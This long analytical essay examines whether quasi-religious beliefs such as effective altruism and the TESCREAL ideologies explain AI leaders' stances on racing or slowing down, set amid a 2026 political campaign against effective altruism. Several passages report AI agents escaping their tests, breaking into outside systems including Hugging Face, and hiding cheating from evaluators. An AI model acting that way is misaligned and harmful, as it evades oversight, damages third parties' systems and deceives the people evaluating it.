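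The comparison with Manson is unfair, because Manson wanted his followers to kill and Yudkowsky argues that such attacks are both wrong and useless. American law doesn't support Andreessen either, since it generally protects speakers who did not intend to provoke immediate lawless action. His moral claim is harder to dismiss, because telling a large audience that a few companies may kill everyone probably does make it more likely that an unstable listener will attack one. But the same is true of any grave warning, including a correct one, and of Andreessen's own manifesto, in which he describes delay as murder. By his own rule, he would be responsible if a reader of the manifesto attacked a regulator.

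Critics also cite the Zizians, a very small group that broke away from the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong. Investigators have linked members of the Zizians to several killings. The victims include a landlord and a US Border Patrol agent, but nobody who worked on AI. Other rationalists regard the group as outcasts, and some had warned people against it before the killings became national news in 2025.

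### The campaign of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slower pace within four days of each other. Right-wing commentators on X soon asked whether somebody had organised the warnings. According to DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, they traced the funding of safety nonprofits such as METR and kept finding links to Effective Altruism.

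On Monday 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and told "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. Vice President Vance told reporters the same day that he suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse" when AI companies begged for regulation, according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. Trump also told Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, that the whole danger was a hoax.

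Trump stood to gain from saying so. According to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), Trump's administration feared that a slowdown would help China and could bring down a stock market that AI shares had pushed up. Congressional elections were also two months away.

By Tuesday the administration was naming EA as its enemy. A post on X read "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would continue to be "AI DOMINANT". Some accounts say Trump posted it, perhaps because the slogan appeared over a picture of him saluting, as Singer points out in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. But Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, attributes it to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The screenshot in Gold (2026),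 *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, is credited to an account called DoWCTO, short for the department's chief technology officer, a title held by Under Secretary Emil Michael.

Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". His superior, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the American military into submission. Their department had its own dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to allow some military uses of its models. The department therefore had a reason to discredit people close to Anthropic, whether or not they wanted to slow AI down.

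Sacks, who invests in AI companies, again used his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". He had given up his formal role on AI by April but still advised Trump. The Los Angeles Times article *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* reports that he also spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign" to alarm the public.

Vance took a different line later that week, at a summit in Los Angeles held by *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He complained that AI developers were saying "we've built Frankenstein" and asking for "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. He told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He also wanted them to give other companies the tools to defend themselves, and said Anthropic was denying those tools to companies desperate for them. Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te* notes that Vance departed from Trump's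 claim of a hoax by admitting the risk might be real.

According to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*, Vance also said that everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest, and that Amodei's motive was not to obtain favourable rules. That is hard to reconcile with the Trojan horse he had suspected on Monday. He has political reasons to keep both positions open, since Thiel and other technology investors financed his rise and many voters fear AI.

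Yudkowsky has for years given the laboratories the same advice as Vance, to stop. But the companies say they cannot stop alone because a competitor would carry on, and Vance did not answer this objection. The phrase "one-world governance" recalls Thiel's fear of a world state, though Vance did not mention the Antichrist. Amodei had proposed agreements between governments, which would leave those governments in place.

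On 16 September Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, made the accusation in the most openly religious terms. Townhall (2026) quotes him telling Fox News that EA, the dominant culture of the AI laboratories, is "really a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". He said its followers had been prophesying the end of humanity since the early 2000s and were obsessed with creating a "machine god". He recommended using AI to create jobs and make America prosperous instead. This recommendation closely matches Palantir's business of selling software that helps companies and governments put AI to practical use.

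On X the same month, Sankar compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. In the Spanish version quoted in ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), he argues that the communist vanguard claimed special knowledge of where history was bound to go, just as the new vanguard does of humanity's probable future. He says both conclude that an enlightened few must restrict everyone else for their own good.

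The campaign continued after the first week. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, citing Axios, describes a memo that circulated in the White House in late September, attacking EA as globalist and cult-like and accusing it of putting "shrimp over families". Some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed shrimp, because people kill hundreds of billions of them a year and they may be able to suffer. By 9 November, when Khaleej Times ran AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the New York Post had called EA a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

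Not all of Trump's allies joined in. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, complained that accelerationists treat anyone who disagrees with them as a supporter of China, and said the country needed time to make the right decision. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, who like Bannon is not part of Silicon Valley's secular subculture, called for a pause at the same conference.

### Critics of the industry make the same charge

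Opponents of the AI companies also talk about a cult, but they mean the people building AI. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) argues that the large technology companies are in thrall to people who expect all-knowing machines to solve humanity's problems and hope to upload their minds and merge with the machines. She thinks the aim is a world in which most people are superfluous. Her main example is Elon Musk, whose rocket company used the prospect of superintelligence to attract investors to its share sale in June.

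Her description fits Kurzweil, partly fits Musk, and fits Andreessen much less well. A company can also mention superintelligence to investors to help sell shares, whatever its managers believe.

Maréchal credits the science writer Adam Becker with naming these beliefs "the ideology of technological salvation." In his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), Becker argues that dreams of a machine paradise and fears of a machine apocalypse both distract people from present problems. He wants to tax the fortunes that fund these dreams and fears. Gyauch-Lewis, who is on the same side of politics, argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) that rich technologists adopted EA because it justified their wealth and power. The White House, by contrast, treats the movement as a threat to the industry.

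These critics want governments to do more about harms that AI already causes. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, faults the administration's March 2026 legislative proposals for leaving out discrimination by algorithms, transparency, environmental damage and the privacy of adults. One of her examples is a program used in American hospitals that assigned Black patients half as much care as equally sick White patients. She also finds an ideology in Sacks's remark that trying to stop technology is "like ordering the tides to stop". Sacks was claiming to know where history must go, and Sankar criticizes the advocates of restraint for doing the same.

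The Townhall columnist, who agrees with Sankar, also wants the authorities to concentrate on present harms such as fraud and deepfakes, but thinks existing laws cover many of them. People who dismiss talk of a machine god as fantasy can therefore still disagree about whether AI needs new rules.

Taken literally, Sankar's own accusation supports regulation. A government that believed a doomsday cult ran the country's leading AI laboratories and was trying to build a god there would inspect those laboratories.

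### What the charge can establish

The origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is false. A forecast is more impressive if it was made early and comes true, yet Sankar finds it suspicious that people predicted disaster "since before AI was a thing". An Economist editorial, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, calls the accusation of cultishness "too crude" and credits effective altruists with repeatedly foreseeing how fast AI would advance. It adds that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios their blogs described years ago.

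That record is mixed, however. Yudkowsky's plan for reaching the singularity had a target date of 2010. The incidents so far confirm that AI agents can escape their tests and break into other people's computers, but they don't come close to confirming that the agents will kill everyone.

Sankar's complaint about an enlightened few has more substance, but it would apply equally to the officials who decide whether an aircraft may fly. People accept those officials because outsiders can check their evidence and elected governments can overrule them. The companies that make the most advanced AI models hold much of the evidence about them, so it is reasonable to ask people who issue warnings to let others verify those warnings.

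The strength of the warnings as evidence also depends on how independent they are. Suppose that hearing one well-informed person warn of a danger doubles the odds that it is real. Ten people who reached the same view separately would raise the odds about a thousandfold (2¹⁰), but if nine of them learned it from the first, the odds would only double. Many people who work on AI safety have read the same authors, gone to the same conferences and taken money from the same few donors, so a long list of their names is weaker evidence than it appears.

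*The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, a hostile account in the Harvard Salient, a student publication, reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism pays recent graduates to organise campus groups, and that its advertisement sought people with an "intuitive grasp of how to build rapport with" 18-year-olds. Such recruitment is a reason not to count each new member as an independent judge of the danger from AI. It is not evidence for or against the doctrine itself, and churches and political parties recruit students too.

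The best response is to look for evidence from outside the community, and some exists. OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, although the admission embarrassed it. The survey published in 2024, with its median estimate of 5%, covered AI researchers in general, not just effective altruists. When the evidence comes from METR, governments could answer the objection about its funders by having a team with different funders repeat the work.

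Money is a poor test of who is right, because both sides have it and spend it on politics. Not all effective altruist money has gone to slowing AI down, either. Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to the movement, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with a conspiracy against AI. According to The Economist, effective altruists probably accelerated AI by helping to start competing laboratories.

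The label "cult" is only partly accurate as a description of how effective altruists live. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* supports the label "secular cult" by pointing to the movement's apocalyptic prophecies and sense of moral superiority, and members do talk about the end of the world more than most people. But cults usually have a leader and punish dissent, while effective altruism has no leader and its members disagree openly about the most important question they face. Ozy Brennan told Religion News Service that at some parties about half the guests believe the others are helping to wipe out the human race.

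### The defenders' reply

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the founders of effective altruism, at first thought the Defense Department's post was satire. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), he replies that donations guided by the charity evaluator GiveWell should save more than 340,000 lives, while the administration attacking the movement has cut foreign aid. He says he is not a "doomer", but thinks effective altruists were right to warn a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted.

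Only the last point bears on AI. Neither saving children from malaria nor caring about shrimp determines whether someone's forecast about superintelligence is correct. The memo's complaint about families touches on a real objection to EA, that it gives too little weight to what people owe their relatives. But an AI that nobody could control would be dangerous to families too.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", because global health and development have received much more of the movement's money for years. He conceded that EA's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them. Robinson also has an interest in the dispute, since he has served on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

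### Public opinion after the campaign

The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans believed that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, but does not give the exact wording of the question or the sample size. Singer cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two thirds of Americans were concerned about how fast AI is developing. He also says, citing the Economist, that most people familiar with EA's principles support them.

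Forlini writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. A single poll can't show this, because measuring a change requires asking the same question before and after. Even if worry did increase, the campaign may have contributed little. During the same weeks, Coxon's warning reached a very large audience and OpenAI paused its training for a second time.

The 63% figure is also less extreme than it sounds. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, like the median researcher, might well call it moderate and still want the United States to stay ahead of China. But if the poll is roughly right, well over half the country shares a fear that Sankar attributes to a cult in the AI laboratories. Sacks could reply that an orchestrated campaign caused this fear, but he would then have to explain why people believed that campaign over the government's.

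## How far the beliefs explain the positions

In "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres try to explain how people's beliefs affect what they do. They ask why so many companies treat AGI as an obvious goal, and answer that seven related ideologies have made it seem like one.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, roughly in order of age. Singularitarianism is the young Yudkowsky's belief that people should help bring about the singularity. Cosmism is the belief that humans will merge with technology and spread through the universe, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

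In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explains that the two co-authors coined the acronym as shorthand for the many long words in the story of the AGI race. But they also claim that the seven ideologies it stands for belong together and motivate the race.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, traces the values behind the pursuit of AGI to eugenics. The main link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to Globaïa's summary, the paper calls modern transhumanism a "second wave" of eugenics, in which individuals choose to enhance themselves without being forced to by a state.

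Huxley's support for eugenics is well documented, but the origin of an idea doesn't show how people use it now. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Verdon's movement cites, was also a eugenicist, and he built much of modern statistics, but statisticians can use his methods without sharing his views. Much of the cruelty of eugenics came from state coercion, which the "second wave" lacks. Showing that eugenic attitudes still shape AI companies would take evidence about the people who work there today.

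The paper also makes an argument that does not depend on history. Jaiswal (2025) notes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, that many AI organisations imagine the AGI they build will be "safe". Gebru and Torres object that engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for. Engineers can check a program that reads chest X-rays against scans that doctors have already diagnosed, but no list of tests covers a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks. Yudkowsky could accept much of this, although Gebru and Torres count him among the ideologues.

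Torres told Religion News Service that many effective altruists think society isn't ready for superintelligence in the near future, while accelerationists think it is. Otherwise, Torres says, both want to colonise space and build a civilisation that spans many galaxies. But the debate over racing is about timing. If both camps hold the same doctrine, it may explain why they argue about superintelligence at all, but it can't explain why one wants to stop and the other wants to hurry.

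Even the future they supposedly share is only partly the same. Yudkowsky wants to end death and Verdon is "for death".

### Objections and replies

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL idea is highly polemical and leaves out parts of AI's history that do not fit it. He added that few scholars have engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the term is fairly new, that people use it more and more, and that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Torres also considers the movement dangerous and often racist, and thinks people have good reason to be upset about it.

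These replies do not address the omitted history, some of which matters. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. They wrote their proposal two years before Huxley's essay and decades before the Extropians. People can therefore want to build a general intelligence without accepting the bundle, though the bundle may have helped revive that ambition after most researchers had turned to narrower problems.

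The fullest criticism is Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some assumptions, for example that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would likewise find American Republicans and Democrats much alike, since both believe in elections and free speech. The mistake is to assume that everyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs accepts them all. An effective altruist may fear AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

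Brennan's later view that Andreessen expects AI to be something like the internet doesn't fit well with this, because such a future would not be very strange.

Torres answers that the divisions are like family disputes, which can be vicious even though the relatives share almost everything else. Brennan partly agrees, remarking that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran". But knowing that two people share a belief system isn't enough to predict which side each will take when its followers disagree.

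Torres and Brennan also disagree about whether the beliefs amount to a religion. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes Torres attributing them to a "bunch of 20th-century atheists" whose lives lacked the meaning that religion had provided. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that. Brennan thus more or less accepts that the movements serve the function of a religion.

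Philosophy matters more to the dispute than Brennan allows. Brennan argues that people who think AI could cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI and people who don't will worry more about climate change, so the real dispute is about facts and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Bostrom had mostly the same expectations about technology in his 2003 and 2026 papers, but he gave different advice on speed because he counted different people's lives in each.

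### What executives write

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to measure faith in technology in the writings of AI leaders. He began with 19 executives and investors who have great power over how companies fund and build AI. He found 32 essays, opinion pieces and book chapters of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017, and kept two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

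The "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" is Pérez-Urbina's name for an excessive trust in technology to solve social problems. It has four parts: seeing social problems as technical ones, looking for a single fix, ranking technology above other remedies, and a "Cult of Technology", or quasi-religious confidence in its power. He labelled sentences that expressed or opposed the doctrine. A promise of prosperity for everyone through AI counts for it, while a proposal to reduce a risk through law counts against it. He counted the labels per 1,000 words and gave double weight to the most central or forceful kinds of statement. If *P* is a text's total for the doctrine and *A* its total against, then

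adherence = *P* − *A*, and balance = min(*P*, *A*) / (*P* + *A*).

A text with *P* = 10 and *A* = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. A balance of zero means the text is completely one-sided, and one half means the two sides are equal.

The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the authors differed widely. Andreessen's two essays were extremely one-sided in their enthusiasm, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's scaling policy strongly opposed the doctrine. Ten of the 14 texts combined a utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable engine of progress. All except Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged some risk and then answered it in a way that favoured technology. Pérez-Urbina classes *Machines of Loving Grace* as "Benign Techno-Optimism" because Amodei tempers great hopes with doubts and non-technical remedies. Pérez-Urbina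 also suspects that such writing may protect the industry from tougher criticism.

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Altman's score rose sharply between a Washington Post opinion piece in July 2024 and a post on his own website that September. His view of history is unlikely to have changed in two months. More probably he wrote differently for a different audience, and Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may not reflect a change of conviction.

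Pérez-Urbina attributes the recent enthusiasm to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and rivalry with China. He notes that four of the five texts with the most "cult" language appeared after ChatGPT. This is weak evidence because ten of the 14 texts appeared after ChatGPT, so five chosen at random would usually include three or four of them. The five texts that most favoured single fixes also all date from that period, but this would happen by chance about one time in eight.

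His scoring also makes some cautious people look like believers. A technical remedy for a risk counts double in the doctrine's favour, even if the remedy is research on keeping AI under control. Of the 19 leaders, 18 did not sign the 2023 call for a pause, and he takes this as a sign that they disagreed with its concern for safety. But Yudkowsky didn't sign it either, because he thought it understated the danger.

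Above all, the study measures what a few people published, not why they act. It omits Musk and Hassabis because neither had written anything that met its criteria. Pérez-Urbina leaves the quasi-religious side of the leaders' language for later research and suggests interviews to find out whether they hold the doctrine consciously.

Nobody appears to have published such interviews, or a survey of why AI workers favour racing or restraint. The available testimony conflicts. A press report quoted by New Savanna (2026) says that more and more researchers in Silicon Valley believe AI will achieve what religions claim for their gods. But Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, drawing on personal experience of Silicon Valley, says that abstract longtermist considerations "do not guide" people's "daily decisions" there. Both may be right, because people can hold such beliefs without applying them to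 their everyday work.

### Extinction and apocalypse

Thomas Moynihan, a historian who studies how people came to think about human extinction, argues in the magazine Noema that forecasting extinction differs from prophecy. A religious apocalypse gives history a meaning and shows believers what their suffering was for, whereas extinction ends history and leaves nobody to learn anything.

Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature, supports the first half of this contrast. He told Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse?*, that apocalypse was not a negative idea in the ancient world. The word means "revelation", and apocalyptic texts encouraged people in times of persecution. By that standard, Kurzweil's promise that humans will become a million times more intelligent is more apocalyptic than Yudkowsky's warning. Yudkowsky's warning also differs from the final judgement, which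 Torres hears echoed in talk of an AI catastrophe. The final judgement separates the saved from the damned, but Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, including the people who warned against it.

Moynihan's distinction works less well when someone believes that what people do in the next few years will lead either to extinction or to a civilisation among the stars. This belief gives the present generation a decisive part in history, so it can provide the sense of mission that the function test checks for. Some forecasts also give extinction itself a meaning. Moravec, for example, thought humanity could fade away contentedly because its machines would carry on its culture.

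### When the money came

Robert Geraci, who compared the work of AI writers with ancient apocalypses in 2010, now also stresses money. He told Fauria that the fantasy wasn't making much money twenty years ago, but now "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". The Immanent Frame similarly describes the claim that technology must advance, whatever people decide, as a "genius marketing tool of enchantment".

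Geraci doesn't think money explains everything. He believes that people are inherently religious, and that AI attracts technologists who have given up ordinary religion. Jeremy Nixon, the founder who compared AI's arrival to the Second Coming, similarly says in the report New Savanna quotes that he and his peers grew up with books such as Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* and saw AI as a more real and more powerful alternative to God. His account is good evidence about himself but weaker evidence about his peers.

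The timing helps to separate belief from profit as causes. Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky were already predicting the singularity in the 1990s, when there was little money in it, so profit can't have created their belief. When Fauria asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually answered "yes". But the believers of the 1990s produced books and mailing lists, and the race between giant companies began only after the technology worked well enough to attract huge investment. Belief could therefore have inspired some of the pioneers without being what keeps the race going.

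Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* makes a much larger claim for belief, that doctrines about the end times have driven many of the most important events in history "in one way or another". It says Hitler's promise of a thousand-year Reich partly motivated the Second World War. The qualifiers "partly" and "in one way or another" make the claim hard to refute, but they leave unclear how much the doctrine added to ambitions for land and power.

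### Comparing people

A belief helps to explain a position if people who hold it take that position more often than otherwise similar people who don't. Altman and Yudkowsky both feared superintelligence in 2015, so that fear can't explain why Altman founded OpenAI while Yudkowsky asked for a ban.

People who don't hold the belief are also on both sides. Zuckerberg was promoting Meta's own AI when he made his remark about people who talk as if they were creating God. Tegmark, who favors restraint, told Fauria that the scientific case for humans merging with machines is "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife". Torres, the best-known critic of the ideologies, thinks that pursuing the TESCREAL vision would end in human extinction and, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That is close to what Yudkowsky wants. Torres, Tegmark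 and Yudkowsky share an expectation of disaster, not a hope of salvation through machines.

Positions can also change while the belief stays the same. Yudkowsky first tried to hasten superintelligence and later opposed it, but he always expected it to determine the future. Between January and September 2026, Amodei reversed his advice on a slowdown in response to events, while his hopes and fears about powerful AI changed little.

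The beliefs may still have an effect. A belief may influence what someone does only in combination with other motives or circumstances. Altman's fear of superintelligence led to a new company partly because he also distrusted Google and could raise money. The same belief may also push people towards opposite extremes. Someone who thinks AI is like a better spreadsheet has little reason either to devote a career to building it or to call for air strikes on data centres. Both responses make more sense for someone who expects superintelligence. The belief might then make each believer's position much more extreme without favouring either racing or restraint on average.

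There are too few cases to measure an effect, and these people are known because their positions are unusually strong. Even if a belief doubled the chance of favouring racing, from one third to two thirds, comparing four believers with four other people would show no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction, about one time in four. Most of the evidence also consists of public statements, which people choose with an audience in mind. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since someone who has already joined an AI company has a reason to adopt beliefs that make the work seem noble.

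The Berkman Klein Center's *Two warring visions of AI* (2024) quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman as saying that both camps sincerely believe their proposals could affect countless people. He may well be right, but someone can sincerely hold a belief and still act mainly for money.

### Revenue, China and technical judgement

The pursuit of revenue explains the conduct of more companies than any eschatology does. In the March 2025 market figures that Pérez-Urbina used, Microsoft, Amazon and Google together had 73% of the market for generative AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders clearly expected AGI, had 13%. The companies do not divide neatly into believers and others, because Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI's models and Google had bought DeepMind. Still, the figures suggest that large companies will pay to continue work that believers began, whether or not they share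 the belief.

But critics can use revenue to explain almost anything. They say a company races because it wants profit, and asks for a slowdown because it is ahead and wants to protect its profit. An explanation that fits both positions has the same weakness as the TESCREAL thesis, and is useful only when it rules something out. For example, someone motivated only by money would not give up a large sum to criticise an employer, but Coxon did when he left Anthropic before receiving any shares.

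Someone who favours speed only out of fear of China should want to keep advanced chips from it and should accept a slowdown that reliably binds both countries. Amodei takes both positions, although he thinks a general slowdown is unlikely soon. Thiel rejects even rules that bind China too, because he fears the authority that would enforce them, so the rivalry can't be his only reason. The rivalry also explains little about OpenAI's founding, since the competitor Altman named in his 2015 email was Google. The argument about China became more pressing later, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025.

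Technical judgement has become a stronger explanation for the positions because some of the disputed claims now have empirical evidence behind them. The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can attack outside systems without being asked to, and researchers have caught models hiding cheating from their evaluators. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence for an early stage of recursive self-improvement.

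Other claims still rest on argument. Nobody has measured whether self-improvement will continue until machines far surpass people, whether a superintelligence would have goals that lead it to kill everyone, or whether people would get a second chance after losing control. Estimates of the probability of extinction are therefore judgements, even when given as percentages. The optimists' largest claims are no better supported. No experiment shows that AI will end ageing, that markets will make superintelligence safe, or that a superintelligence would remain an obedient tool.

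The known incidents can justify pausing a training run until the company has repaired its test environment, and an atheist who expects nothing cosmic from AI could agree. They can't by themselves justify a worldwide ban lasting decades, or a charge of murder against people who delay AI. The further a position goes beyond what has been measured, the more it depends on assumptions and the more a quasi-religious belief can influence it. Such a belief can also affect how people interpret the measurements. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may see a break-in by AI agents as its beginning, while another person sees a badly secured test.

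### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Evidence helps to distinguish two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | belief) / P(evidence | money).

A sincere believer and a salesman are about equally likely to give investors a speech about a glorious future, so the speech is almost no evidence of belief. But if 30% of sincere believers would give up valuable shares to issue a warning, and only 3% of people who mainly wanted money would, then seeing someone do it would multiply the odds in favour of belief by ten. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why one expensive choice can be stronger evidence of belief than many manifestos.

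A sacrifice is evidence that a belief explains someone's position only if the person making the choice bears the sacrifice and the belief predicts that particular choice. Verdon's sacrifices for his chip company don't meet the second condition, because confidence in the chips would also explain them. A pause that helps reassure customers is weaker evidence than one that only loses them.

Private letters are useful because their writers have less reason to please the public. Altman's 2015 email to Musk shows that beating Google was part of the plan from the start. But Altman was writing to a potential donor, so the email was partly a pitch. Notes that leaders wrote only for themselves, or private messages in which they contradicted their public forecasts, would reveal more.

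Another test is how people respond when their predictions fail. The dates that Vinge predicted and the young Yudkowsky aimed for have both passed. Missing a date doesn't make a forecast religious, since engineers and economists miss dates too. Someone who treats it as an ordinary forecast should ask which assumption failed and become less confident, whereas someone who needs it for a sense of purpose may just choose a later date. The same test applies to people who predict that AI will remain a harmless tool, now that some models have attacked systems outside their tests.

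Researchers could test whether the belief or the job came first by asking students what they expect from AI and how fast they want it to advance, then asking them again after some have joined AI companies and others have gone elsewhere. If students who expected superintelligence were more likely to join, the belief probably influenced their choice of work. If the expectation grew mainly after they joined, the job, the salary or what they saw in the laboratory would be a better explanation.
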